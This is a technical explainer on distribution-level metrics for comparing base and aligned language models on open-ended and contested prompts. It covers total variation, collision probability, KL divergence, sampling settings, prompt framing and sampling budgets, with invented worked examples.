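# Distribution-level metrics for comparing base and aligned language models on open-ended prompts

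## Comparing whole sets of answers from a base model and its aligned version

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and therefore to every possible answer to a prompt. Developers usually build one in two phases. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues documents in the style of that text. Post-training turns the base model into an aligned model, which answers questions and follows instructions. Distribution-level metrics measure how post-training changed the full spread of answers to a prompt, whereas an ordinary evaluation reports an average score.

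Distribution-level metrics matter most on open-ended prompts, such as requests to write a story, suggest a career or say whether voting should be compulsory. A model given the same prompt fifty times will return fifty answers, some alike and some not, so one answer each from a base model and its aligned version is very weak evidence of how the two differ. For *Beyond One Output* (2026), Reif, Yang and colleagues interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models, one of whom complained that any single output from one model could also have come from the other. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), which compares base and tuned models, shows through experiments that an evaluation with one call per question cannot detect that a model has stopped sampling properly.

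### From a prompt to a distribution

During pretraining, a model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in real documents, and an optimiser adjusts its parameters to give the true token more probability. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares checkpoints from Olmo 3, an open model family. The Olmo 3 base model was pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens and then on a further 100 billion in a second stage. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that if internet users have answered a question in different ways, the pretraining objective pushes the model toward giving each answer about as often as they did. Post-training does not push the model to match those frequencies.

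Post-training can have several stages. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on demonstrations of good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict those choices, and further training moves the language model toward answers with high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model to the pairs without a separate reward model. The main Olmo 3 assistants went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Because "aligned" covers quite different training procedures, researchers have to name the checkpoint they used in a comparison.

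Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the formula for the ideal end point of reward training with such a penalty. Write b(y) for the probability of answer y in the starting model, r(y) for its reward, and β for the weight of the reward against the penalty. The optimum gives answer y the probability

p(y) = b(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Σ b(y′) · exp(β · r(y′)),

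where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Suppose the starting model gives two opposed answers equal probability and the reward favours one of them by 0.1. At β = 10 the split becomes 73 to 27. At β = 50 it is 99 to 1. A slight majority among the people who labelled the data can end up as near unanimity in the model. Practice does not follow the formula neatly, though: when Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) strengthened the penalty in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, which ought to have preserved variety, the variety of answers to each prompt fell.

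To produce an answer, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end marker. Sampling settings change these probabilities at every draw. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, so values below 1 shift probability toward the likely tokens and values above 1 spread it more evenly. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A model's response distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible answers to one prompt under fixed settings.

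For most prompts, nobody can write down the full distribution of a model's answers, because the possible answers are endless. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, found a prompt where this is feasible, a request for a random integer between 1 and N. The metric was total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It equals the share of probability that would have to move for the two to match. With N at 30, the base version of gemma-3-4b, a small open model from Google, was 0.135 away from a uniform distribution. The tuned version was 0.966 away, with practically all its probability on the number 17. In all fifteen pairs of models with usable answers, the tuned version was farther from uniform than the base version. Top-p sampling at 0.95 added a median of only 0.035 to the distance, so the concentration comes almost entirely from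 the models, not the sampler.

### What an average leaves out

In an invented example, a base model answers "Should voting be compulsory?" a hundred times, and a reader sorts the answers by the position they take. Two different post-training runs turn the model into aligned versions A and B.

| | Yes | No | Both sides | No answer | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 30 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
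| Aligned version A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Aligned version B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The average, which counts a yes as +1, a no as −1 and everything else as 0, is identical for the base model and version A. Their most common answer is also the same, "both sides". But the total variation distance between them is 0.64, which means that 64 of the hundred answers would have to change category to turn one set into the other. The base model gives an outright yes in three conversations out of ten, and version A never does. An average quality rating could also fail to show this difference, since graders could reasonably give four out of five to every answer in both rows.

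### What can change

Post-training can change the typical answer. A model that goes from 60 yes and 40 no to 40 yes and 60 no is as varied as before, but it now leans toward no. Dierking and colleagues deliberately produced such shifts by fine-tuning models toward one end of a cultural-value scale, such as individualism against collectivism. The models' ordinary answers shifted in the same direction, including on topics absent from the training and where the base model had leaned toward the opposite end.

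The spread of answers can narrow or widen, whatever the typical answer is. A simple measure of spread is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. If answers count as the same when they take the same position, the collision probability is 0.30² + 0.30² + 0.36² + 0.04², or 0.31, for the invented base model and 1 for versions A and B. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) subtracts the collision probability of a target distribution from the model's own. It defines a positive gap as mode collapse and a negative gap as over-dispersion. The word "collapse" therefore presupposes a target. Without one, we can report only that the aligned model's answers are less spread out than the base model's.

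Tuning can remove or add particular kinds of answer while leaving much else intact. Ansari found that base models gave multiples of ten (excluding the ends of the range) at 0.92 to 1.12 times their fair share, and tuned models at 0.00 to 0.12 times. A single measure of spread would not show which numbers had become rare or disappeared. Some losses are also desirable. On *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models draw values from a specified distribution, base models occasionally produce values that the distribution does not allow. Tuning removes many of these errors but often removes legitimate variety too, so a single total distance combines the improvement with the loss.

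A measure of variety alone will misdescribe one change that Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) found in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They asked the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 each of 434 controversial yes-or-no questions five times, and had GPT-4 label every answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most base answers took one side, while most chat answers presented both, so views that had appeared in separate samples now appeared together in one. The chat answers were also far more similar from sample to sample, and about eleven times as long on average.

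Sorensen and colleagues named the two arrangements Overton pluralism and distributional pluralism. They call an answer correct if somebody can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. The set of all reasonable answers is the Overton window, after the political science term for the range of acceptable opinion. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it presents the whole window, which it can do in a single response that synthesises the answers. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a named population if it gives each answer as often as that population does.

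Lake and colleagues loosened the distributional definition to require only that different views appear in different samples, without comparing them to the views of a population. This looser definition is the practical one for comparing two models on a question that nobody has put to the public, but it supports weaker claims. A base model that answers yes in 30 of 100 samples may not match public opinion in any actual country. For this reason, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that claims about pluralism must identify the people whose judgments they are based on.

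Sorensen and colleagues also define steerable pluralism, the ability to adopt a given perspective on request. Samples from a neutrally worded prompt can't show whether a model has this ability. Dierking and colleagues distinguish between a model whose default answers have narrowed and one that has lost the ability to take the other side when told to. Either can happen without the other. For example, version B of the voting model may still argue well against compulsory voting if a user asks it to.

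### One prompt at a time, or all prompts together

Everything so far concerns the distribution for one prompt. Many published numbers come instead from a pooled distribution, in which the evaluator throws together answers to many prompts and treats them as one sample. Kirk and colleagues wrote down both. Let D be any diversity measure. Their per-input diversity applies D to the K answers for each prompt separately and averages the results over the N prompts. Their across-input diversity takes one answer from each prompt and applies D once to that mixed set. With 16 answers to each of 500 inputs in a summarisation task, the model after RLHF was much less varied than the model after supervised fine-tuning when they measured per input. Across inputs the difference was small. (Both models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so this is a comparison between stages of post-training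 and not one with the base model.)

A model's pooled outputs can vary even when its answers to each prompt do not. For example, a model with a different fixed answer to each of a hundred prompts produces a hundred different texts. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov et al., 2024) separates the two sources of variety: H(X) = H(X | T) + I(X; T). H(X) is the entropy, or total variety, of the pooled outputs. H(X | T) is the variety that remains once the prompt T is given, and I(X; T) is the variety that comes from differences between prompts. For the model with fixed answers, H(X | T) is zero, so all the variety comes from differences between prompts.

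Pooling answers across prompts is even more misleading on contested questions. Suppose a base model answers yes half the time and no half the time on each of a hundred questions, while its aligned version always answers yes on fifty of them and always no on the other fifty. Both models answer yes 50 percent of the time overall, so any distance between their pooled yes/no distributions is zero. Yet the total variation distance on each question is 0.5. Computing the metric for each prompt and then averaging avoids this problem.

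Pooling answers is useful for detecting sameness across unrelated prompts, such as a repeated template, tone, or closing sentence. Kirk and colleagues interpreted their small drop in across-input diversity as evidence of such sameness. Lake and colleagues reported both the pooled share of each stance and the consistency of stances within each question, and their conclusion depends on both.

### Without an answer key

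When a task has checkable answers, as arithmetic does, an evaluator can discard the wrong ones before measuring variety. Karouzos and colleagues did this on six tasks to find out how much variety was lost only because the model gave fewer wrong answers. On IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, 83 percent of the drop in variety remained among correct outputs, compared with 38 percent on MBPP, a set of programming problems. Answers to contested questions can't be filtered this way. On PRISM, which covers contested topics and values, the answers from their reasoning-trained Olmo model converged in overall meaning but still contradicted one another, and the researchers could not determine whether the contradictions reflected a real plurality of stances or incoherence.

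Many open-ended questions also lack a reference set because, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how often people would give each answer. Ansari could compare against an even spread because that is the obvious ideal for a random number. Sorensen and colleagues could compare models with survey respondents in Japan, Germany and the United States because the questions were multiple-choice and the responses were on file. For open-ended questions, they suggest building the Overton window by hand, by surveying a population, clustering the replies and polling again on which clusters are reasonable. This is slow and requires many judgment calls, and a badly drawn window produces false balance.

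Text also has no agreed units for comparison. Reif and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but every story was about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Whether those stories are similar depends on what the reader cares about.

That leaves the base model to compare against. It is a useful baseline for measuring change, but a poor standard for how the aligned model should answer. One of the base samples that Lake and colleagues print is a stray block of computer-readable data instead of an answer, and a raw distance from the base model counts the loss of that block the same way as the loss of a minority argument.

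### Where the measurements came from

"Mode collapse" first described a failure of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, which could get stuck producing a few kinds of picture. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus about OpenAI's text-davinci-002, did much to spread the term to language models. When asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the model replied nearly the same way every time, saying that there is no one answer. A coder might well label this reply "both", although it hardly presents a range of views. When asked for a random number up to 100, the model strongly favoured 97, while the base model davinci chose almost evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and 1.9 soon produced incoherent text, so a lower effective temperature doesn't fully explain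 the narrowing.

The post first blamed RLHF. Its author later learned that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF and corrected the title. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that collapse was stronger in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples, than in RLHF models. It also reported that some RLHF models had higher entropy than their base models. The mistake shows the risk of inferring a cause from outputs alone. Later studies, including one by Kirk and colleagues and *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured the training stages separately.

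Many of the metrics also came from image generation. Jalali and colleagues divide them into reference-dependent and reference-free metrics. Reference-dependent metrics compare generated images with real ones. The Fréchet inception distance gives one overall distance between the two sets, while precision, recall and coverage measure how far each set falls within the other. Reference-free metrics, such as the Vendi score, need only the generated set and estimate how many distinct items it effectively contains. MAUVE applied the reference-dependent approach to text. When two language models are compared, the base model's answers take the place of the real photographs. The analogy is weakest here, because the base model's answers are not necessarily a fair standard for the aligned model's, as real photographs are for generated ones.

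### Choosing a family of metrics

Version A of the voting model never takes a side and version B always takes the same one, yet most metrics barely separate them. Their distances from the base model are 0.64 and 0.70, their answers are equally uniform, and each keeps one of the base model's four kinds of answer. Only checking which positions the answers take distinguishes the two versions, so an investigator has to decide what to find out before choosing a metric. In the table, an embedding is a vector that a fixed model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the noise floor is the value a metric takes between two samples from the same model.

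| Question | Family of metrics | Version A against base | Version B against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anything changed? | A test of the difference against the noise floor | Yes | Yes |
| How far? | Divergence between the models' probabilities, or distance between embeddings of their answers | 0.64 (total variation) | 0.70 (total variation) |
| Is it narrower? | Diversity of each model's answers to the same prompt | Collision probability up from 0.31 to 1 | Collision probability up from 0.31 to 1 |
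| What is missing? | Coverage of the base model's kinds of answer | 1 of 4 kinds remains | 1 of 4 kinds remains |
| Which side gained? | Stance coding | Neither; "both sides" gains 64 points | "Yes" gains 70 points |

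## Drawing comparable samples from the two models

For any family of metrics, sampling decisions can change a result about as much as post-training does. Lake and colleagues measured how closely each model's answers to one set of questions resembled one another, and they closed more than half of the gap between a base and a chat model just by changing the base model's prompt.

### The model pair

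A clean comparison needs a base model, the aligned model that its developers built from it, and preferably the checkpoints in between. The Allen Institute for AI released this full sequence, which it calls the model flow, for Olmo 3, along with the training data (*Olmo 3*, 2025). It also released thousands of intermediate checkpoints for the previous generation, OLMo 2 (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). Two late pretraining checkpoints make a useful control, since post-training can't have caused any difference between them.

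As of late 2026, several other model families can also be compared stage by stage. The table draws on the model lists in *Represented but misread* (2026), *Coopshift* (2026) and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which used matched checkpoints for other purposes. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and RL for reinforcement learning.

| Family | Checkpoints after the base model | Point to watch |
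|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | SFT, DPO and final, for both a reasoning line (Think) and a chat line (Instruct); RL-Zero, with RL straight from the base model | Instruct training starts from a Think checkpoint |
| OLMo 2, 1B to 32B | SFT, DPO, final | The 1B release has an extra RL checkpoint |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT, RL, DPO, final | RL comes before DPO |
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT, DPO, final | The base model is Meta's Llama 3.1 |
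| Zephyr 7B | SFT, DPO | The base model is Mistral 7B |
| InternLM2 7B | SFT, final (after RLHF) | Two releases look like the base model |
| Qwen3 8B | Final only | Nobody can separate the stages |

A model's release name doesn't reliably show which checkpoint it was trained from. The InternLM2 developers fine-tuned internlm2-base-7b, as *Coopshift* points out, while the similarly named internlm2-7b had additional pretraining. Using internlm2-7b as the base would attribute the effects of that pretraining to alignment. For Olmo 3, *Answering in the User's Variety* lists the chat line as running from the base model to Instruct-SFT, but Karouzos and colleagues note that Instruct-SFT started from the Think-SFT checkpoint, so the step covers two rounds of fine-tuning. Such mistakes rarely show in the models' answers, so the only reliable way to avoid them is to check the developers' documentation.

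Developers of closed models usually give access only to the finished assistant, through an interface that may add instructions and restrict the sampling settings. Lake and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo but had no base model to compare it with. Some open-weight releases, such as Qwen 3 32B, also come without a base model. Much of the evidence on matched pairs therefore comes from models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and outsiders can't check whether it applies to the largest closed systems.

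### Getting the base model to answer

A base model continues text, and an answer is only one plausible continuation of a question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2024) lists others: the same question again, new questions, background information, and answers that are incoherent or not very helpful. Given only the prompt "Should voting be compulsory?", a base model might write the rest of an exam paper. Most diversity metrics would score a hundred such continuations very highly.

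A question-and-answer frame makes an answer the likely continuation. Lin and colleagues used one with a heading for the query, a heading for the answer and a fence around each text. The closing fence also gives the sampling program a place to stop. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples before the real question. Their own method, URIAL, also adds general instructions to be helpful, honest and safe, and uses three examples written in the style of an assistant, typically with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary. The URIAL prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

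GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of Llama 2 7B's answers at 3.05 out of 5 with the frame (162 words on average), 3.32 with three plain examples (87 words) and 4.22 with URIAL (200 words). The chat version scored 4.10 (247 words). The plain examples had short answers, which presumably explains the drop to 87 words. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so their scores measure how well each prompt elicits an answer but not the spread of answers.

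Lake and colleagues measured the spread of answers with a similarity score, the average proportion of word stems that two answers to the same question share.

| Llama 2 7B | Controversial questions: similarity | Words | Advice and other open questions: similarity | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, bare prompt | 0.17 | 37 | 0.11 | 149 |
| Base, URIAL | 0.23 | 203 | 0.24 | 261 |
| Chat | 0.36 | 412 | 0.34 | 552 |

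URIAL closed 32 percent of the similarity gap on the controversial questions and 57 percent on the others, without changing the model's parameters. Length may explain some of this, because longer answers share more common words. But URIAL also made the base model's stances more consistent within each question, which length doesn't obviously explain.

URIAL's prompt steers the base model on how to handle contested questions, which is the behaviour the investigator wants to measure. Its instructions include the words "you can reject to answer some controversial topics", and one of its three examples declines a request for ways to torture a friend. URIAL is therefore a poor way to find out which positions the base model takes when nobody has told it how to behave, though it is a good way to test what post-training adds beyond a well-written prompt.

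The plain frame is the safest main condition, with the bare prompt (less guidance) and URIAL (more guidance) as checks. The frame is too weak if many base answers are off-topic, and too strong if they are full of stock assistant phrases. If the prompt includes examples, several sets are better than one. Lin and colleagues tried a second set of three examples with Mistral 7B and the average quality score barely changed (4.64 against 4.63), but they did not test whether the spread of answers was equally stable.

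### The chat template on the aligned side

Developers train an aligned model on conversations in which special markers open and close each turn. The chat template puts the same markers around the user's text when the model is in use. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) ran five instruction-tuned models with and without the template. On six of their nine tasks, they drew ten answers to each of 512 prompts at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and averaged the embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. On the other three, they measured the variety of topics or names across 1,024 answers.

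Diversity was lower with the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one story-completion task, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.19 with the template and 0.38 with the bare instruction. Yun and colleagues then replaced the template's markers with meaningless ones, and in another condition with just the words "user" and "assistant". Both formats gave less diversity than the bare instruction.

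When the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model themselves, however, the template lowered variety on seven tasks but raised it for travel and book recommendations. Their topic measure cannot exceed 1 by its printed formula, yet they report values above 4, so only the direction of those comparisons is reliable. Some of the extra variety without the template may also come from worse answers. Without it, their fine-tuned model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 39 to 24 percent, and its answers to general questions scored lower with a reward model.

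The diversity tests establish that format changes an aligned model's spread, but they included no base model, so they don't establish how much of the gap between base and aligned models comes from format. An investigator can measure this by running the aligned model twice, once in its chat template and once in the frame used for the base model. The difference between the aligned model's two runs comes from the format, while any difference between the two models in the shared frame comes from their weights. The templated run still belongs in the report because it resembles what users see. Running the base model in the chat template is less informative, because its training data may not have included the template's markers.

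### Temperature and top-p

Identical sampling settings affect the two models differently, so using them doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose that one token decides between yes and no, and that the base model's split is 60 to 40 and the aligned model's is 90 to 10. At temperature 0.6, the splits become 66 to 34 and 97.5 to 2.5. If the sampler then applies a top-p of 0.95, it removes the aligned model's "no" altogether, because "yes" alone has more than 95 percent of the probability. A reader of the samples would conclude that the aligned model never answers no, even though it gives "no" a 10 percent probability before these settings are applied.

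Another option is to run each model at the settings its developers recommend. This suits a comparison of products as people use them, but the differences can then reflect the developers' choice of settings as well as the effect of training. For a claim about the models themselves, the natural default is temperature 1 with no top-p cutoff, which samples from each model's own probabilities. These settings produce more stray text, particularly from the base model.

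Karouzos and colleagues sampled all thirteen of their Olmo 3 models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, then reran the base model at its recommended settings of 1.0 and 0.7. The matched settings lowered the base model's average embedding distance by about 11 percent, much less than the 62 percent drop from the base model to Think-SFT. On the contested prompts of PRISM, they lowered the embedding measure by 10 percent and a measure of varied wording by 37 percent, so the effect of matching depends on the metric. The rerun supports their claim that settings don't explain the main gap. However, it can't isolate the effect of temperature, because it changed temperature and top-p together, in directions that partly offset each other, and only for the base model.

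Raising the temperature is also the obvious way to try to restore variety that post-training removed. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by measuring precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible under a reference distribution, and recall, the share of the reference distribution that the model's output covers. Usually only a small part of the vocabulary is acceptable as the next token. They estimate that 90 percent of the probability falls on under 4 percent of the vocabulary in story writing and on 0.03 percent in programming. A language model gives every token some probability, and a higher temperature shifts probability toward the unacceptable ones.

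Longer answers are more likely to contain an unacceptable token. If draws are independent and one token in a thousand is unacceptable, 82 percent of 200-token answers contain no unacceptable tokens. That share falls to 13 percent if one token in a hundred is unacceptable.

In the experiments, recall on a toy multiplication task rose with temperature at first and then dropped to zero. On programming problems and stories, it improved little or not at all before it fell. Yun and colleagues found that a higher temperature reliably increased diversity, although less so under the chat template. The two findings are compatible because recall measures only variety that the reference also contains, whereas Yun and colleagues measured how much answers differ from each other, and garbled answers differ a great deal.

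Neither result is conclusive for contested questions. Verine and colleagues did not test such questions or compare base models with their aligned versions. A stance may also depend on one or two early tokens, which a moderate increase in temperature could change without making the rest of the answer unusable. A practical approach is to sample both models at several temperatures, such as 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.3, and plot diversity against the share of usable answers for each model. If the aligned model's curve lies below the base model's at every share of usable answers, the choice of temperature can't explain the narrowing. If the curves cross, any claim of narrowing should state the temperature at which it holds.

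### Length, reasoning text, refusals and stray output

Base and chat answers can't be compared on word overlap when their lengths differ as much as in Lake and colleagues' test, and many embedding models process only the first few hundred tokens. Truncating both sets to the same length is simple but can badly distort stance. If a chat answer gives 200 words for compulsory voting and then 200 words against it, cutting it at 200 words makes it look like a yes. Summarising every answer with another model keeps both halves but puts all the answers into that model's style, which hides differences in wording and may remove hedges. Asking for about a hundred words works on the aligned model but not reliably on the base model.

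No fix is fully satisfactory, but the best available practice is to code stance on the full text, compute wording and embedding metrics on both full and truncated text, and check whether the conclusion holds for both. Karouzos and colleagues argue that length does not predict diversity, since grade-school maths answers and TruthfulQA answers both average about 140 words but have embedding distances of 0.13 and 0.26 respectively. Those figures are averages over all thirteen models, so they compare tasks and do not show whether an aligned model's longer answers to the same prompt affect its score.

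Some aligned models write out reasoning before the answer, which the interface often hides from the user. Karouzos and colleagues removed it before computing any metric. The remaining distribution is

p(answer) = Σ p(reasoning) · p(answer | reasoning),

summed over all possible reasoning texts, which is the right object for a study of what users read. If the reasoning stays in, variety in the working can hide sameness in the conclusions.

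They also suppressed reasoning by opening the model's turn with an empty reasoning block, and concluded that diversity did not recover on any task. Their scores support this for PRISM (0.09 with reasoning, 0.10 without it and 0.41 for the base model), but not for summaries of Reddit posts, where the final Think model rises from 0.16 to 0.32 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.35. However, those summaries beat the reference summary only 12.5 percent of the time, down from 38 percent with reasoning, so the recovered variety may be mostly error. Suppression also puts the model in a condition it wasn't trained for, so it works better as an extra test than as the main comparison.

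Refusals and off-topic text call for a decision that can determine the whole result. Take another invented set of a hundred answers from each model:

| | Yes | No | Refusal | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Aligned model | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 |

The total variation distance is 0.60 with four categories (yes, no, refusal and off-topic). Merging refusals and off-topic text into "no answer" reduces it to 0.20. Dropping both reduces it to zero, because each model's remaining answers split evenly between yes and no.

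All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Dropping the non-answers compares the models' positions when they take one, but hides that the aligned model now declines to answer most of the time, which could be the most important change on a contested question. Merging the non-answers treats a refusal that seems deliberate the same as a page of stray code. Lake and colleagues' "other" category has this weakness because it includes both off-topic answers and answers that don't address the question. Separate categories are the better default, with a second result for the answers that remain after dropping both. A study that reports only cleaned samples can't be interpreted without a count of what the researchers removed.

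### Dividing the budget

Studies vary widely in how many prompts they use and how many answers they draw for each. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of about 500 prompts per task, and Lake and colleagues drew 5 answers to each of 434 questions. Yun and colleagues generated 1,024 news items from a single instruction.

Suppose the aim is to estimate how much post-training changes the rate of yes answers, averaged over contested questions of some kind. With N prompts, m wordings of each prompt and K samples per wording from each model, the variance of the estimate is roughly

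V = a/N + b/(N·m) + c/(N·m·K).

Here a is the variance of the true change from prompt to prompt, b is the variance between wordings of the same prompt, and c is the variance from sampling single answers. Adding prompts shrinks all three terms, whereas drawing more samples shrinks only the last.

Plausible values are 0.09 for a and 0.36 for c, with one wording per prompt and b set to zero for simplicity. With 2,000 answers from each model, the standard error is 0.068 for 20 prompts with 100 samples each, 0.025 for 200 prompts with 10 samples each, and 0.020 for 400 prompts with 5 samples each. The last step gains little, and very small samples make metrics that describe the spread within a prompt less reliable. With five samples and four stance categories, Lake and colleagues could obtain only six different values of entropy per question, and an answer with a one-in-ten chance will be absent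 from five samples more often than not. Between 10 and 20 samples on a few hundred prompts is a sensible default. A claim about one particular question instead needs hundreds of samples of that question.

Paraphrases matter on contested questions because wording can imply a position. A model may answer "Should voting be compulsory?" differently from "Should the state force people to vote?" Four wordings with five samples each are usually more informative than twenty samples of one wording. Both models must get the same wordings, and the investigator should compute diversity within each wording before averaging, just as with separate prompts.

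The prompt is the unit of analysis. Answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence about prompts in general, so 500 prompts with 16 samples each amount to 500 observations, not 8,000. The standard procedure is to compute the metric for each model on each prompt, take the difference, and resample whole prompts with all their answers to get a confidence interval. If several prompts share a topic, such as ten about immigration, it's safer to resample whole topics. Part of the sampling budget should go to a second batch from the base model, to measure the noise floor, which is the difference that sampling alone produces.

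### A settings record

Even careful studies omit some sampling details. Karouzos and colleagues report their sample counts, temperature, top-p and length limit, but their descriptions of set-up and implementation don't include how they framed the prompts for the base model. *Answering in the User's Variety* sets a good standard for identifying models by giving each checkpoint's exact name, download dates and a snapshot hash, a code that fixes one version of the files. Readers should expect the following from any comparison of a base and an aligned model.

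| Setting | What an adequate entry contains |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact checkpoint names and snapshot hashes; the parent of each checkpoint, with the documentation that confirms it |
| Questions | The full list, the rule for choosing them, and every wording |
| Base model's prompt | The complete text, including any examples and instructions, and the rule for where an answer ends |
| Aligned model's prompt | The chat template and system prompt; results in the base model's frame as well |
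| Sampling | Temperature, top-p and any other cut or penalty for each model; results at several temperatures |
| Length | The token limit, the share of answers that reached it, and the mean length for each model |
| Reasoning text | Whether the researchers kept, removed or suppressed it; how many runs ended before an answer |
| Refusals and off-topic text | Separate counts for each model; results with and without them |
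| Budget | Numbers of prompts, wordings per prompt and samples per wording |
| Uncertainty | An interval from resampling prompts or topics; the metric's value between two batches from the base model |
| Raw answers | All of them, including those that the researchers left out |

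## Measuring divergence from the models' own probabilities

With open weights for both the base model and its aligned version, an investigator can compute the probability each model assigns to any text, including text the other model wrote. A divergence based on these probabilities needs no embedding model, judge or list of categories. It reflects every difference between the two models, which is also its main weakness on contested questions.

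The two models must share a token vocabulary, as a base model and its aligned version usually do. Each model scores the same answer after its own prompt. If the models end their answers with different markers, the investigator should treat those markers as one token, or the mismatch will inflate the measured divergence.

### Two directions, two answers

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write a(y) for the probability that the aligned model gives to answer y, and b(y) for the base model's. The divergence of the aligned model relative to the base model is

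KL(a‖b) = Σ a(y) · log[a(y) / b(y)],

summed over all possible answers. This is an average over the aligned model's answers of how much more likely each one is under the aligned model than under the base model, on a log scale. Swapping a and b gives KL(b‖a), an average over the base model's answers. Both are zero when the models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Logarithms to base 2 give a result in bits, and natural logarithms give nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

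Suppose a base model answers yes and no equally often, and its aligned version answers yes 99 percent of the time. In a second scenario, both models answer yes and no equally often, but the aligned model opens every answer with a greeting that the base model produces with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, whether yes or no follows.

| Change in the aligned model | Yes / no | KL(a‖b), bits | KL(b‖a), bits |
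|---|---|---|---|
| Stance only | 99 / 1 | 0.92 | 2.33 |
| Greeting only | 50 / 50 | 20 | Infinite |
| Both | 99 / 1 | 20.92 | Infinite |

In the first row, KL(a‖b) cannot exceed 1 bit, however rare "no" becomes, because the base model gives "yes" half of its probability and the aligned model can at most double that. KL(b‖a) has no upper limit. It reaches 3.98 bits when "no" falls to one answer in a thousand, and it is infinite when "no" disappears. KL(b‖a) is therefore more useful for measuring what post-training removed.

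KL(a‖b) responds more than KL(b‖a) to what post-training added. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) includes a simulation in which a trained distribution drifts slightly from the base distribution overall and also puts 5 percent of its probability on a new kind of output, far from anything the base produces. Adding the new output raised KL(a‖b) from 0.043 to 0.745 nats, but raised KL(b‖a) only from 0.043 to 0.094 nats.

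The greeting dominates both divergences. It adds 20 bits to KL(a‖b) although no stance has changed, and it makes KL(b‖a) infinite because the aligned model gives the base model's ordinary answers zero probability. Even if the aligned model skipped the greeting once in a million answers, KL(b‖a) would still be about 20 bits higher than if it never used the greeting.

### From whole answers to tokens

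Nobody can sum over all possible answers, but the probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. For an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

log[a(y) / b(y)] = Σₜ log[a(yₜ | y₍<t₎) / b(yₜ | y₍<t₎)],

where y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before position t. Now average over the aligned model's answers. At each position, averaging over the next token gives the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, and a second average covers the different openings that could have led there:

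KL(a‖b) = Σₜ E[KL(a(· | y₍<t₎) ‖ b(· | y₍<t₎))].

E means the average over openings that the aligned model writes. The formula is the chain rule for KL divergence. Each extra token can add to the total, so a model that writes 400 words can diverge more than one that writes 40. Dividing by length removes that effect but makes a difference in stance hard to detect. If a single token decides between yes and no, its 0.92 bits come to about 0.002 bits per token in a 400-token answer.

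### Estimating it from samples

The simplest estimator draws M answers from the aligned model, computes log[a(y) / b(y)] for each, and takes the mean. It is unbiased, meaning it gives the right value on average. Its variance is 1/M times that of a single log ratio. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this variance is often large and that the estimate can be negative, although the true divergence never is.

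In the stance example, a "yes" contributes 0.99 bits and a "no" contributes −5.64. Ten draws are all "yes" about 90 percent of the time, which gives an estimate of 0.99 and a computed standard error of zero. If one of the ten is a "no", the estimate drops to 0.32.

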